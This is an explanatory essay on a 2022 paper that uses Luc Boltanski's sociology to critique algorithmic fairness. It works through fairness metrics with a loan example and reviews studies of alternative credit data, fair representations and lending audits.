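# "From Reality to World": John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué on AI fairness

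## The paper and the ideas it borrows from Boltanski

Banks, employers and courts use computer programs to score people on how likely they are to repay a loan, do well in a job or reoffend before trial. Many of these programs use machine learning, which means they work out their scoring rules from past cases instead of following rules written by people. Researchers and journalists have shown that such scores can disadvantage women or black people, and a field usually called fair machine learning has developed to measure and correct the problem. In 2022 Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué published "From Reality to World. A Critical Perspective on AI Fairness", a theoretical paper about that field, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They ask what people rely on when they call an algorithm unfair, and what happens to that complaint when the algorithm's input changes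 from categories, such as gender or occupation, to detailed records of behaviour. To answer, they draw on the work of the French sociologist Luc Boltanski.

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué had different backgrounds. John-Mathews was a data scientist with degrees in economics and philosophy who, according to aivancity, a French school of artificial intelligence, began a doctorate in ethics at Paris-Saclay University in 2018. His thesis makes four critiques, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's announcement of its defence. One is the argument from Boltanski, and two others concern the limits of methods for explaining what opaque models do. Cardon, a professor of sociology at Sciences Po in Paris and director of its Médialab, had written books on online culture and on the algorithms that order information on the web. Balagué, a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, trained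 in statistics and management and did research on modelling consumer behaviour online, according to her curriculum vitae. She was also vice-president of France's National Digital Council from 2013 to 2016, according to her biography on Risk.net.

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué are linked through Good in Tech, a research chair on responsible technology. IMT, a group of engineering and business schools that includes Balagué's, launched the chair with Sciences Po in September 2019, using money from companies including Danone and the IT firm CGI. Balagué co-directed the chair, John-Mathews coordinated it, and it funded the paper. The authors declare no conflict of interest. This setting probably helps explain why a piece of social theory ends with a model of corporate responsibility.

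John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué reason by analogy and collected no new data. In a table, they set the features of Boltanski's "tests" beside those of machine-learning systems, then carry conclusions from one column to the other. They call the approach "mainly speculative". An analogy can suggest what to investigate but cannot show what is true, so the paper's argument depends on how well the comparison fits and on evidence that other people gathered.

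### Reality, world and the tests

The concepts come from Boltanski's *On Critique* (2011), a short book based on three lectures he gave in Frankfurt in 2008. Boltanski had worked in the 1970s with Pierre Bourdieu, whose circle then treated domination as something that the sociologist sees and ordinary people mostly miss. In the 1980s he and his colleagues started from the opposite view, that ordinary people criticise all the time, often shrewdly, and that the sociologist's task is to find out what their criticisms rest on. Their school, known as pragmatic sociology, studies how people criticise and justify arrangements in concrete situations.

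A hiring round is an example of what Boltanski calls a *reality test*, an organised occasion on which some people judge and rank others. An employer advertises a post, sets the qualifications, interviews the applicants and ranks them. This only works because everyone involved accepts certain descriptions, such as "graduate", "skilled worker" or "five years' experience". Institutions keep those descriptions stable. Universities award the degrees, states record age and sex, and labour agreements define the occupations. *Reality*, in Boltanski's sense, is the social order that institutions hold in place through shared categories and tests. The tests in turn reinforce the categories, because every graduate who gets the job confirms that the degree counts.

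Boltanski uses *world* to mean everything else, including whatever no category captures. An applicant may have spent three years nursing a parent and learned a lot that does not fit on a CV. Boltanski compares reality and world to what the economist Frank Knight called risk and uncertainty, where only risk can be assigned a probability. People can set out to know and represent reality, but nobody can describe the world in full, and it is always changing.

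The English edition defines the world as "everything that is the case", while the 2022 paper has "everything that happens". The difference comes from a sentence in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. According to *De la critique, une critique sur le geste radical de Luc Boltanski*, an essay in the journal *EspacesTemps*, the philosopher Louis Althusser found the German hard to translate into French and considered three versions, one of them close to "everything that falls on us". The paper's wording suits Boltanski better because he describes the world as a flow of events more than an inventory of facts.

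The distinction matters for fairness because it separates two ways of objecting to a test. Suppose a rejected applicant shows that the employer marked down people with North African surnames. She is using a category that everybody recognises, and she wants the employer to follow its own stated rules. Boltanski calls such criticism reformist, while John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué call it *realist*. Another applicant might object that degrees, job titles and years of service don't show what he can do, and that the whole format is arbitrary. He rejects the categories themselves, which both Boltanski and the paper call *radical* criticism.

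The 2022 paper loses part of Boltanski's idea of radical criticism. In *On Critique*, radical criticism starts from what he calls existential tests, experiences such as humiliation or contempt for which no recognised format exists. His example is the experience of homosexuals, who for centuries could express what they went through mainly in novels, plays and paintings. That experience only later became the basis of a public movement and then of laws that recognise homophobia as an offence, so something from the world changed reality. In the 2022 paper, the radical critic objects only that the test leaves out facts about the candidate and so misses what is singular about him. An employer could answer that complaint by collecting more data, but it is much less clear that more data would answer someone who feels humiliated.

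The paper uses "realist" in a sense close to the everyday one, unrelated to philosophical realism, the view that things exist independently of what anyone thinks about them. A realist critic in the paper's sense may well believe that race and gender are entirely social constructions, so long as she uses them to make her case. Boltanski observes that people in ordinary disputes "do not demand the impossible". For example, a waiter does not think it unjust that he is not a university professor, because he knows he would fail the exams. In *The Fragility of Reality* (Boltanski, Rennes and Susen, 2014), a published conversation, Boltanski accepts "realism" as a name for the way people come to terms with how things are. Someone who takes a job he disapproves of may find parts of it interesting after a few years, since hardly anyone can live in permanent contradiction.

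"From Reality to World" uses "reality" and "world" in Boltanski's senses. Powerful people and institutions reshape reality by changing the categories, the rules and the tests. The world is what escapes the categories, and nobody shapes it to order. The title can also be misread as saying that AI used to describe reality and now shapes a world, which is nearly the reverse of Boltanski's usage. The "world" in the title is what builders of data-hungry systems say they have captured, a claim that John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué think is false.

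John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué add in a footnote that the world, as Boltanski conceives it, cannot be biased. A bias is an unequal distribution between groups, and there are no groups until somebody applies a category. A log of telephone calls, for example, shows no gender gap until someone sorts the callers into women and men. This follows from the definitions and is not a finding about data. It doesn't make a company's call log neutral, because someone decided which acts to record.

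### Four spaces

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué apply Boltanski's tests to algorithms using a scheme from computer science that divides an automated decision into "spaces". The *observed space* is the input data, written X, which in a hiring system includes gender, qualifications and past jobs. The *decision space* is the output, Y. Slides from Dares' *De l'éthique de l'IA à la future régulation de l'IA act*, which cite the paper, give the possible outputs of a recruitment system as a score, a list of accepted or rejected candidates, or a recommended career path.

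The *hypothesis space* lies between X and Y and holds the qualities that designers intend the decision to rest on. An employer wants competent and motivated people, but no database has a column for competence, so the designers look for columns that approximate it, such as diploma or length of service. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué use the term for an ideal that exists only in the designers' minds, which differs from its textbook meaning in machine learning, the set of rules among which a learning program can choose.

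People can argue about fairness in the hypothesis space, which designers set out before training. A data scientist can ask whether the system treats equally competent black and white applicants differently, because she can name the quality being compared and say which columns stand for it. The authors argue that she can no longer do this once the input consists of tens of thousands of tiny signals. During training, the model builds its own intermediate representation of people, which the authors call the *statistical space*. In a neural network, this space consists of the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Its contents need not match any word that people use. It might contain something like a tendency to smile in a video interview, but someone would still have to identify it.

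The authors go a little far when they infer that unfairness then becomes very difficult to check. That is right for comparisons at equal competence, but an auditor can compare the hiring rates of women and men using only the decisions and the applicants' gender, however opaque the model is. She does lose a way of telling whether the difference behind a gap is legitimate.

### Two credit files

Two datasets on borrowers illustrate the change. The German credit dataset, long a standard for testing scoring methods, covers 1,000 past loan applicants, 700 of them rated good risks and 300 bad. It describes each applicant by 20 variables, most of them qualitative, such as sex, personal status, credit history and the purpose of the loan. The employment variable has only a few possible values, from unemployed to highly qualified. Applicants would recognise themselves in these descriptions.

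The Chinese file, which Lu, Zhang and Li used in a 2019 study of credit risk, looks very different. For each applicant the lending platform gathered

- online purchases, with the time of the order, the product, the price, the quantity and the recipient;
- mobile phone records, including call history, detailed use of apps and GPS tracks;
- social media activity, including posts with their time stamps and the numbers of followers, comments and "likes" on the Weibo platform.

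These are behavioural traces, or records of single acts. They don't describe what kind of person the applicant is, and there is no obvious reason why the hour of an online order would bear on the ability to repay.

The contrast is real, but the authors chose the two files to highlight it, and two examples cannot show how far lenders in general have moved from one format to the other. The difference is also one of degree, since a follower count is a summary statistic much like an entry in the German file. The Chinese data fit the analogy with Boltanski's tests less well, because someone who sits an exam or attends an interview knows it is a test and can prepare for it or protest it, while someone ordering shoes does not think she is applying for a loan.

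### Why people came to distrust social categories

The 2022 paper largely takes discontent with categories for granted. Two of its authors, John-Mathews and Cardon, tried to explain it in a companion article, *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI* (2023), which appeared in the 2022 volume of *Sociologica*. They attribute it partly to intellectual changes. Social scientists spent decades showing that people construct statistical categories and that these reflect old power relations, and the public has learned to suspect that official figures, such as the unemployment rate or GDP, are shaped to suit political needs. Economists meanwhile pressed statisticians to replace occupational classes with continuous measures such as income.

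The rest of the criticism concerns how people want others to see them. Patients do not want to be reduced to their disease, or customers to their purchases, and people increasingly want to choose which identity they present. Broad groups also hide differences among their members. As analysts added gender, origin, religion and life path to the older divisions of class, their descriptions became more accurate but harder to take in. John-Mathews and Cardon say that academic criticism did not cause popular criticism, but that the two converged.

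They then claim that this distrust favoured the move to machine learning, because methods that rely on categories could not cover the variety of events. This is plausible, but they support it with other sociologists' work and do not test it against rival explanations. Cheap sensors, cheap computing and the hope of better predictions might have produced the same change without a crisis of categories. Their account of the traces is more convincing. Traces exist only where somebody has installed a device to collect them, each kind covers a narrow activity, such as browsing or paying by card, and private companies control most of them. Even the richest file is therefore a selection that falls far short of "everything that happens".

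They also point out that without the categories, people lose a way to compare their results with those of others. A category ties a person to a population. If a bank records that an applicant is a woman, anyone with access to the figures can compare her result with those of women and men in general and see any pattern of refusals. A string of traces has no such reference population. John-Mathews and Cardon conclude that this makes it much harder to show that a result is unfair, so people who resent the categories also need them to support a complaint.

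In their 2022 paper, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué argue that critics of unfair algorithms mostly use established categories, above all gender and race. Engineers respond with fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how an algorithm treats two or more groups. Because the categories are crude, these corrections leave many injustices untouched, and some researchers look for fairness in more detailed data instead. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué think those researchers mistake their data for the world. The result is what Boltanski calls complex domination, in which those in power respond to criticism by constantly changing the tests. They propose keeping the detailed data but adding a "critical space", where many parties examine a model and agree on new categories for judging it.

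## Fairness as equal treatment of groups

Realist critics typically show that a bank's program turns down more women than men, or that a court's program wrongly flags more black defendants than white ones. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué think such criticism misses too much, but the case for it, which begins with the law, is stronger than they allow.

Legislators write discrimination law in terms of groups. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics. EU law is less uniform. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on a long list of grounds, but it does not directly bind companies. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the directives that fill part of this gap. They cover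 race, ethnic origin and gender both at work and in the supply of goods and services, but religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work.

One can also calculate a gap between groups for an opaque model, and anyone who finds a gap can ask the company to explain it. The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias is easier to measure in one central program than in the scattered judgements of many officials. He thinks the approach has achieved little overall, but he credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several corrections. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased program for screening CVs, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

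Calculating a gap requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The EU loosened this restriction in July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added *Article 4a* to the EU AI Act. The article lets companies and public bodies that provide or deploy any kind of AI use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems.

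Processing sensitive data to correct bias must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, cannot do the job. Whoever uses the sensitive data must secure it, control and document access, keep it from other parties and record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessity", which the Council and Parliament raised, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's data protection authorities had also asked for strict necessity in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

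Sex and age are not on the EU's list of special categories, so a lender can compare men with women without an exemption under Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. The article does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Other parts of the Act do require this of providers of high-risk systems, but for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, the duty starts only on 2 December 2027.

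### One lender, three metrics

Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, and three are especially common. For a loan application, A is the applicant's group, R = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan (R = 0 if not), and D = 1 if the lender approves it. P is probability, and the bar (|) means "among".

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | A = woman) = P(D = 1 | A = man)

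Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | R = 1, A = woman) = P(D = 1 | R = 1, A = man)

Equalised odds requires that equality and a second one, among people who would default:

P(D = 1 | R = 0, A = woman) = P(D = 1 | R = 0, A = man)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. Sixty of the men would repay, and the lender approves 54 of them and 8 of the other 40. Forty of the women would repay, and the lender approves 28 of them and 12 of the other 60. The lender then lowers the score that women need, and approves 36 of the women who would repay and 15 of those who would not.

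| | Men | Women, original threshold | Women, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 62% | 40% | 51% |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Would repay, out of those approved | 87% | 70% | 71% |

At the original threshold, women are 22 percentage points behind men on demographic parity and 20 points behind on equal opportunity. Equalised odds also fails because it includes equal opportunity, although the lender approves the same share of women and men who would default. Lowering the threshold achieves equal opportunity exactly. Demographic parity still fails, by 11 points, and so does equalised odds, because the lender now approves 25% of the women who would default but only 20% of the men who would.

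Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, so the lender doesn't have to make up for the fact that 60 men but only 40 women would. Demographic parity requires the lender to make up for that difference, whatever its cause. The lender can calculate approval rates from its records, but it has to estimate the other two metrics because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

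### Correcting a model, and why the metrics conflict

Changing the threshold is a correction after training, which adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model. Engineers can also make corrections before training by changing the past cases the program learns from, for instance by including more women who repaid. ("Preferential sampling" is a method of this kind, though John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué cite it as a correction during training.) During training, engineers can make the program minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups. A larger penalty makes the gap smaller, usually with more errors. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers all three kinds of correction, and users choose the method and the metric.

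Correction after training is the simplest to carry out and the most open to legal challenge. Treating groups equally by one of these metrics can mean treating individuals with the same score differently. The lender in the example approves some women whose scores would have got a man rejected. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) writes that a separate threshold for black defendants in the United States would in many instances break the law against treating people differently by race.

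The choice of metric matters because the metrics conflict. This became widely known through COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested in the two years after their assessment, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled "high risk". Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that black and white defendants with the same label were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims fit the data, but ProPublica was applying equalised odds, while Northpointe was applying sufficiency, which requires a prediction to mean the same thing for every group.

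Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that the two standards are generally incompatible, and the loan example shows why. Suppose the lender achieved equalised odds by approving 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. It would approve 54 + 8 = 62 men and 36 + 12 = 48 women. Of the approved men 87% would repay, but of the approved women only 75%. In general, if a share p of a group would repay, and the lender approves a share t of those people and a share f of the rest, then

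share of approved applicants who repay = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

When t and f are the same for both groups but p is not, the results differ unless f is zero. Sufficiency also requires a match among rejected applicants, so the two standards can both hold only if the lender makes no mistakes or the groups repay at the same rate. Green calls both situations exceedingly rare. Even a lender that made no mistakes would approve 60 men and 40 women and so fail demographic parity.

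After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers devised statistical measures of fairness for standardised tests in schools and workplaces, and by the mid-1970s they knew that the measures conflicted. This research had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade, which Regoli and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of agreement on what makes discrimination unfair. No formula can settle that question, so whoever picks a metric should justify the choice to the people it affects.

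### The objections to group metrics

John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué raise four objections, most of which they take from other writers. One is that bias has structural causes. They present this as a prominent criticism and cite Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and Virginia Eubanks, for the point that data reflect the power relations of the society that produced them. A lender can equalise its approval rates for men and women without changing the reasons why women earn less. But this is more a reason not to expect too much of a metric than a reason not to use one. The paper's own illustration is weaker. They imagine a team of data scientists, mostly men, who try to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women and may discriminate themselves. That could happen, but anyone can check their work by comparing the program's decisions for men and women.

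A second objection is that the categories are too crude. Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued in 2019 that thinking along a single axis, such as gender or race, fails to address the social context. Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued the same year that fairness methods can be ineffective, and sometimes dangerously misguided, in the settings where people use them. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton warned in 2020 of harmful side effects. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué add Boltanski's idea that the world always overflows the categories of reality. They also say that a metric's value is "always inaccurate" because it comes from historical data. That goes too far, since a lender can recalculate its approval gap every month from the decisions it has just made.

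Crude categories hide differences within groups. Regoli and colleagues give the example of age, where people under 30 might do as well as people over 60 while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. An auditor can respond by drawing narrower groups or crossing them, for example by looking at black women separately, but the groups then become more numerous and smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, many of which will hold only a handful of people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard metrics often raise false alarms in such small groups, while fixed cut-offs miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and report the smallest gap that the data could reveal. For the smallest groups, it will often be impossible to tell whether a gap exists.

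The third objection, about inequality within a group, is the most serious. In support of it, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué cite work by Till Speicher and colleagues, and Fazelpour and Lipton's warning that narrow corrections lead people to neglect some injustices. When the lender lowered its threshold, it approved 11 more women, all of whom may be among the better off. If half of the women are well off and half are poor, and the lender originally approved 20 of the 50 in each half, it now approves 31 of the well-off women and still only 20 of the poor ones. The well-off women have caught up with the men, at 62%, while the poor women remain at 40%. Closing one gap has therefore created a 22-point gap between well-off and poor women.

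The reply is that "well off" and "poor" are categories too. Describing this injustice requires dividing the women by income, and the lender can then measure the gap between the two groups and correct it. The example shows that gender alone was not enough, which is a reason to add categories, as far as the data allow, rather than abandon them.

The last objection is that making a program fairer may make it less accurate. "From Reality to World" cites earlier work on this trade-off and gives the example of a hiring program that uses applicants' addresses. Addresses correlate with race but may also correlate with skills, so removing them may make the program fairer and less accurate. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the case. The lender's original rule was right about 162 of 200 applicants, approving those who would repay and rejecting those who would default. With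 the lower threshold for women, it is right about 167, because 8 of the 11 additional women approved would repay. The lender loses money on the change only if each default costs more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times the profit on a good loan.

That could easily happen, since a lender can lose the whole sum on a default but earns only interest on a good loan. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué infer that companies will rarely correct unfairness without a binding mechanism. This seems right, and it supports regulation, which would need a way to measure compliance.

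"From Reality to World" uses Boltanski to connect these objections to the crudeness of categories, which is its main contribution here. The connection holds for the second and third objections but not for the other two, since a finer description of borrowers would neither undo the causes of women's lower incomes nor make defaults cheaper.

### The categories, or the narrow view of the algorithm

Green and Narayanan criticize fairness metrics at least as strongly as John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué do, but their main objection is not to the categories. Green objects that researchers examine a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. He draws on the distinction between formal equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, and substantive equality, which aims to remove social hierarchies.

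Green wants reformers to ask first whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, he accepts the usual metrics. Otherwise he wants reforms that shrink the differences feeding into the decision and reduce the harm it does to the people it goes against. His main example is pretrial detention. He argues that past and present discrimination has left black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes. Even perfectly accurate predictions would therefore send more of them to jail, while satisfying both equalised odds and sufficiency.

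His remedies include less use of detention and better access to education, welfare and housing, which reduce crime. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not increase. For the lender, Green's approach would mean asking why fewer women can repay and what happens to those it refuses. But the title of his article is slightly overstated, because while the groups remain unequal, a lender still has to choose a threshold and the metrics still conflict. The reforms make that choice matter less, and most of them are beyond any lender's power.

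Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people, because officials, managers and rules stand between the two. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than black ones. Megan Stevenson, who studied the change, traced the gap to judges in mostly white rural counties, who eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Adjusting the program's error rates would not have addressed this difference between counties.

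In other cases, systems accuse people, often from flawed data, and give them no way to contest the decision. Narayanan gives the example of an automated system in the Netherlands that falsely accused people of welfare fraud, causing a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. A fairness metric could at most have shown that the false accusations affected some groups more than others. He concludes that metrics are useful as diagnostics because they may reveal that something is wrong with the whole system, but that engineers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

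This evidence points mainly to the narrow view of the algorithm as the problem. Stevenson had to compare black with white defendants to see that Kentucky's reform had unequal results. The categories worked well, but they had to be applied to the releases judges ordered rather than to the program's scores. More detailed data about each defendant would not have changed the judges' habits or, in the Dutch case, the lack of an appeal.

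The diagnosis of John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué fits a different kind of case, in which a system disadvantages people who are not a legally protected group. Journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants from video, and found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind a candidate sharply raised the score. An audit by gender and race might have found nothing wrong, and the journalists had to think of the category themselves before they could test it.

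## Fairness through more detailed data

In the loan example, the lender approved 90% of the men who would repay but only 70% of the women. Lowering the threshold for women closed that gap but also approved more women who would default. Suppose the original gap came from poor records, because many of the women had managed a household's money without an account in their own name. With better information, the lender could approve 36 of the 40 women who would repay and still only 12 of the 60 who would not. Equal opportunity and equalised odds would both hold, with the same threshold for everyone. The lender would also be right about 170 of its 200 applicants, up from 162 under the original rule and 167 with the lower threshold for women. Demographic parity would still fail, since 62 men but only 48 women would get loans.

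John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué use the term *radical response* for the attempt to make AI fairer by replacing categories in the data with fine-grained traces. The best argument for it is that lenders with crude data overlook good applicants, especially those with little formal record, and finer data should help these applicants get approved. If that works, fairness and accuracy improve together, and lenders have a commercial reason to pursue both.

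### A lender that approved everyone

Lenders normally cannot tell whether they have turned away good borrowers. Lu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*, solved this problem by working with a Chinese microloan company that usually accepted about 40% to 45% of applicants. Between 2 and 22 December 2017, the company picked 40% of its applicants at random and approved them all. The researchers followed the resulting 5,214 loans for 13 months. 15% of the borrowers paid every instalment on time, 25% paid late but in full, and 59% defaulted.

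The Chinese credit file described earlier comes from this company, which collected six months of traces on each borrower, with their authorisation. Lu and colleagues condensed these traces and conventional data such as age, income and education into 117 variables. They trained models on two-thirds of the loans and tested them on the rest. With the best method, conventional data explained 12% of the variation in how much people repaid, shopping data 21%, and phone and location data 79%. Adding the other data to the phone data hardly improved the prediction.

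To see who would benefit, Lu and colleagues simulated four ways of approving the best 45% of applicants. They gave the model either conventional data or all the data, and trained it on either borrowers the company had already approved or the unscreened borrowers from the experiment.

| Average among selected borrowers | Past approvals, conventional data | Unscreened, conventional data | Past approvals, all data | Unscreened, all data |
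|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable income in home city (RMB) | 54,016 | 52,040 | 46,779 | 42,541 |
| Monthly income (coded level) | 5.54 | 5.28 | 4.57 | 4.35 |
| Education (coded level) | 4.26 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 3.73 |
| Own a home | 57% | 50% | 41% | 34% |

The additional data made more difference than the unscreened sample did, and shifted loans towards poorer and less educated people. The shift is smaller than it appears in the table, because each rule selected 243 borrowers and the averages leave out the 126 whom all four rules selected. All the selected borrowers were users of the Weibo platform. Lu and colleagues also recorded gender, but do not report a significant difference in it.

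Income, education and home ownership are categories or conventional measures. Without them, Lu and colleagues could have shown that phone data predict repayment, but not that the data help disadvantaged people. Their model with all the data included the conventional variables, and its most important predictor was the average disposable income in the borrower's city. The experiment therefore supports adding traces to categories, but gives little evidence about whether traces could replace them.

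It also leaves open whether the new borrowers would be better off. Detailed data can help a lender find reliable people whom banks overlook, but also people who will pay fines. The company charged fines for late payment, so a borrower who paid late but eventually repaid could be especially profitable. If the company approved only a fifth of applicants, it would earn 81,500 RMB by picking those most likely to pay late without defaulting, compared with 76,200 RMB by picking those least likely to default.

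Lu, Zhang and Li extended the work in *Profit vs. Equality?* (2023), published in *MIS Quarterly*. Smartphone data improved financial inclusion by 23% and profitability by 42%, while social media data improved them by 18% and 33%. Online shopping data could reduce inclusion, perhaps because purchases depend heavily on income. More detailed data therefore doesn't guarantee more fairness, and a lender has to check each kind of data against the categories it cares about. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Assessing loan applicants' credit risk via smartphone activities helps improve financial inclusion* (2023), the researchers acknowledge that they had behavioural data only from the application stage, and that interest rates were fixed regardless of risk, which could have affected the profit estimates.

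### More information about borderline applicants

A lender can collect more data about some applicants than others. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019) worked out when it is worth paying to learn more about an applicant. They propose investigating people near the approval threshold, where new information could change the decision.

They give the example of a lender with $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and investigating an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them produces an expected social benefit of $750. The other eight have no formal history. Loans to half of them would produce a benefit of $1,000 each and loans to the other half would produce nothing, so the average is $500. Without investigating, the lender gives all five loans to the people with histories,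 for a total benefit of $3,750. If it spends $400 investigating the other eight, it can expect to find four good borrowers and lend to them with the remaining $1,600, for a benefit of $4,000. The five applicants with full histories then get no loans.

Cai and colleagues also tested the method on the German credit data. They imagined that the lender initially knew nothing about applicants who did not own their homes except that 60% of them were creditworthy. The lender could pay $100 per applicant to learn what the dataset's ordinary variables implied about that person. With a budget of $150,000 and a requirement that loans to non-owners produce at least $50,000 of benefit, investigating applicants raised the total benefit from $102,000 to $119,000, a 17% increase. This was a simulation, and the benefits came from a model fitted to the same 1,000 people, so a real lender might gain less.

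John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué cite this work as part of the move towards finer data, but it fits their description poorly. The extra information in the German test consists of conventional variables such as employment and credit history. Cai and colleagues give an example of useful new information that any applicant would understand: whether someone pays electricity and phone bills on time. They also define in advance the group they want to help, and guarantee it a minimum benefit.

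### Representations that conceal the group

Another approach, which the 2022 paper also counts as radical, changes the data inside the model. Engineers train a program to convert each applicant's record into a new description, known as a *fair representation*, that helps to predict repayment but does not give away the applicant's gender or race. Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2013. For the lender, it would work as follows:

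1. The engineers choose a number of "prototypes", which are artificial applicants whose characteristics the program will work out for itself.
2. The program replaces each real applicant's record with a set of shares, such as 70% prototype A and 30% prototype B, giving larger shares to the prototypes that the applicant most resembles.
3. It compares the average shares of women and men in each prototype, and adds up the differences.
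4. It measures how well the shares reproduce the original records and how well they predict repayment.
5. It adjusts the prototypes, and repeats the process, to make this total as small as possible:

total = a × (difference between groups) + b × (error in reproducing records) + c × (error in predicting repayment)

The engineers choose the weights a, b and c. Increasing a brings the shares of women and men closer together but usually makes the predictions less accurate.

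Later researchers, including David Madras and colleagues, used *adversarial training*, which involves two neural networks. The first turns the record into a representation and predicts repayment from it. The second, the adversary, predicts gender from the same representation. Engineers alternate between training the adversary to reduce its errors and training the first network to predict repayment well while increasing the adversary's errors. They continue until, ideally, the adversary predicts gender no better than chance.

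Both methods require gender labels during training. Without them, Zemel's program cannot compare average shares, and the engineers cannot tell whether the adversary guessed right. After training, the program can describe new applicants without the labels. If a representation contains no information about gender, any rule that uses only the representation must approve women and men at the same rate, so the target of both methods is demographic parity.

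Fair representations therefore belong mostly to the first position, fairness between groups, as a way of making corrections during training. They resemble the radical response only in that people may find the new description hard to interpret. They do not require behavioural traces. Zemel and colleagues, for example, tried their method on the German credit data, with age as the protected characteristic.

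### Newer evidence from American lenders

Two studies of online lending in the United States give a better idea of what additional data do in practice. *Invisible Primes*, by Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael (working paper 2022, since published in *Management Science*), examines a large lending platform whose model uses education, employment and other information that credit scores leave out. The platform approved 15% to 30% of the applicants with low credit scores whom traditional models would reject, and offered them lower interest rates. The main beneficiaries were "invisible primes", people with short credit histories and low scores who were unlikely to default. Most of their gain came from the additional data rather than from a more sophisticated model.

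Better access to credit also improved borrowers' later finances, an outcome Lu and colleagues had not measured. This is good evidence that lenders miss good applicants when they rely on crude data. But education and employment are the kind of categories that institutions maintain, so the remedy here was partly to use more of these categories.

The second study shows that a model with detailed data can still misjudge whole groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (December 2025, revised June 2026) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US platform made in 2019. The platform used traditional and non-traditional data but left out race and gender, as US law requires. If a lender judges risk accurately, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk.

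Loans to women earned an annual return of 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Men and Black borrowers had therefore received relatively favourable terms. Coots and colleagues considered whether the platform had accepted lower returns from safer customers, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups. They also simulated every approved applicant taking the first loan offered. The gaps remained, so differences in how people shop for loans do not seem to explain them.

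The most likely cause was miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks did not match actual defaults. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data. The substitute overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. When the researchers added race and gender, the predictions matched the defaults for every group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have barely revealed the problem. The chance that the model would rank a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid rose only from 66.5% to 66.7%.

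The correction would be illegal under US law and would also hurt a disadvantaged group. Approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women but fall by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Whether that is fairer depends on what fairness means. Prices would match risk more closely, but Green would ask why Black borrowers default more often. Coots and colleagues mention that borrowers with similar incomes may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

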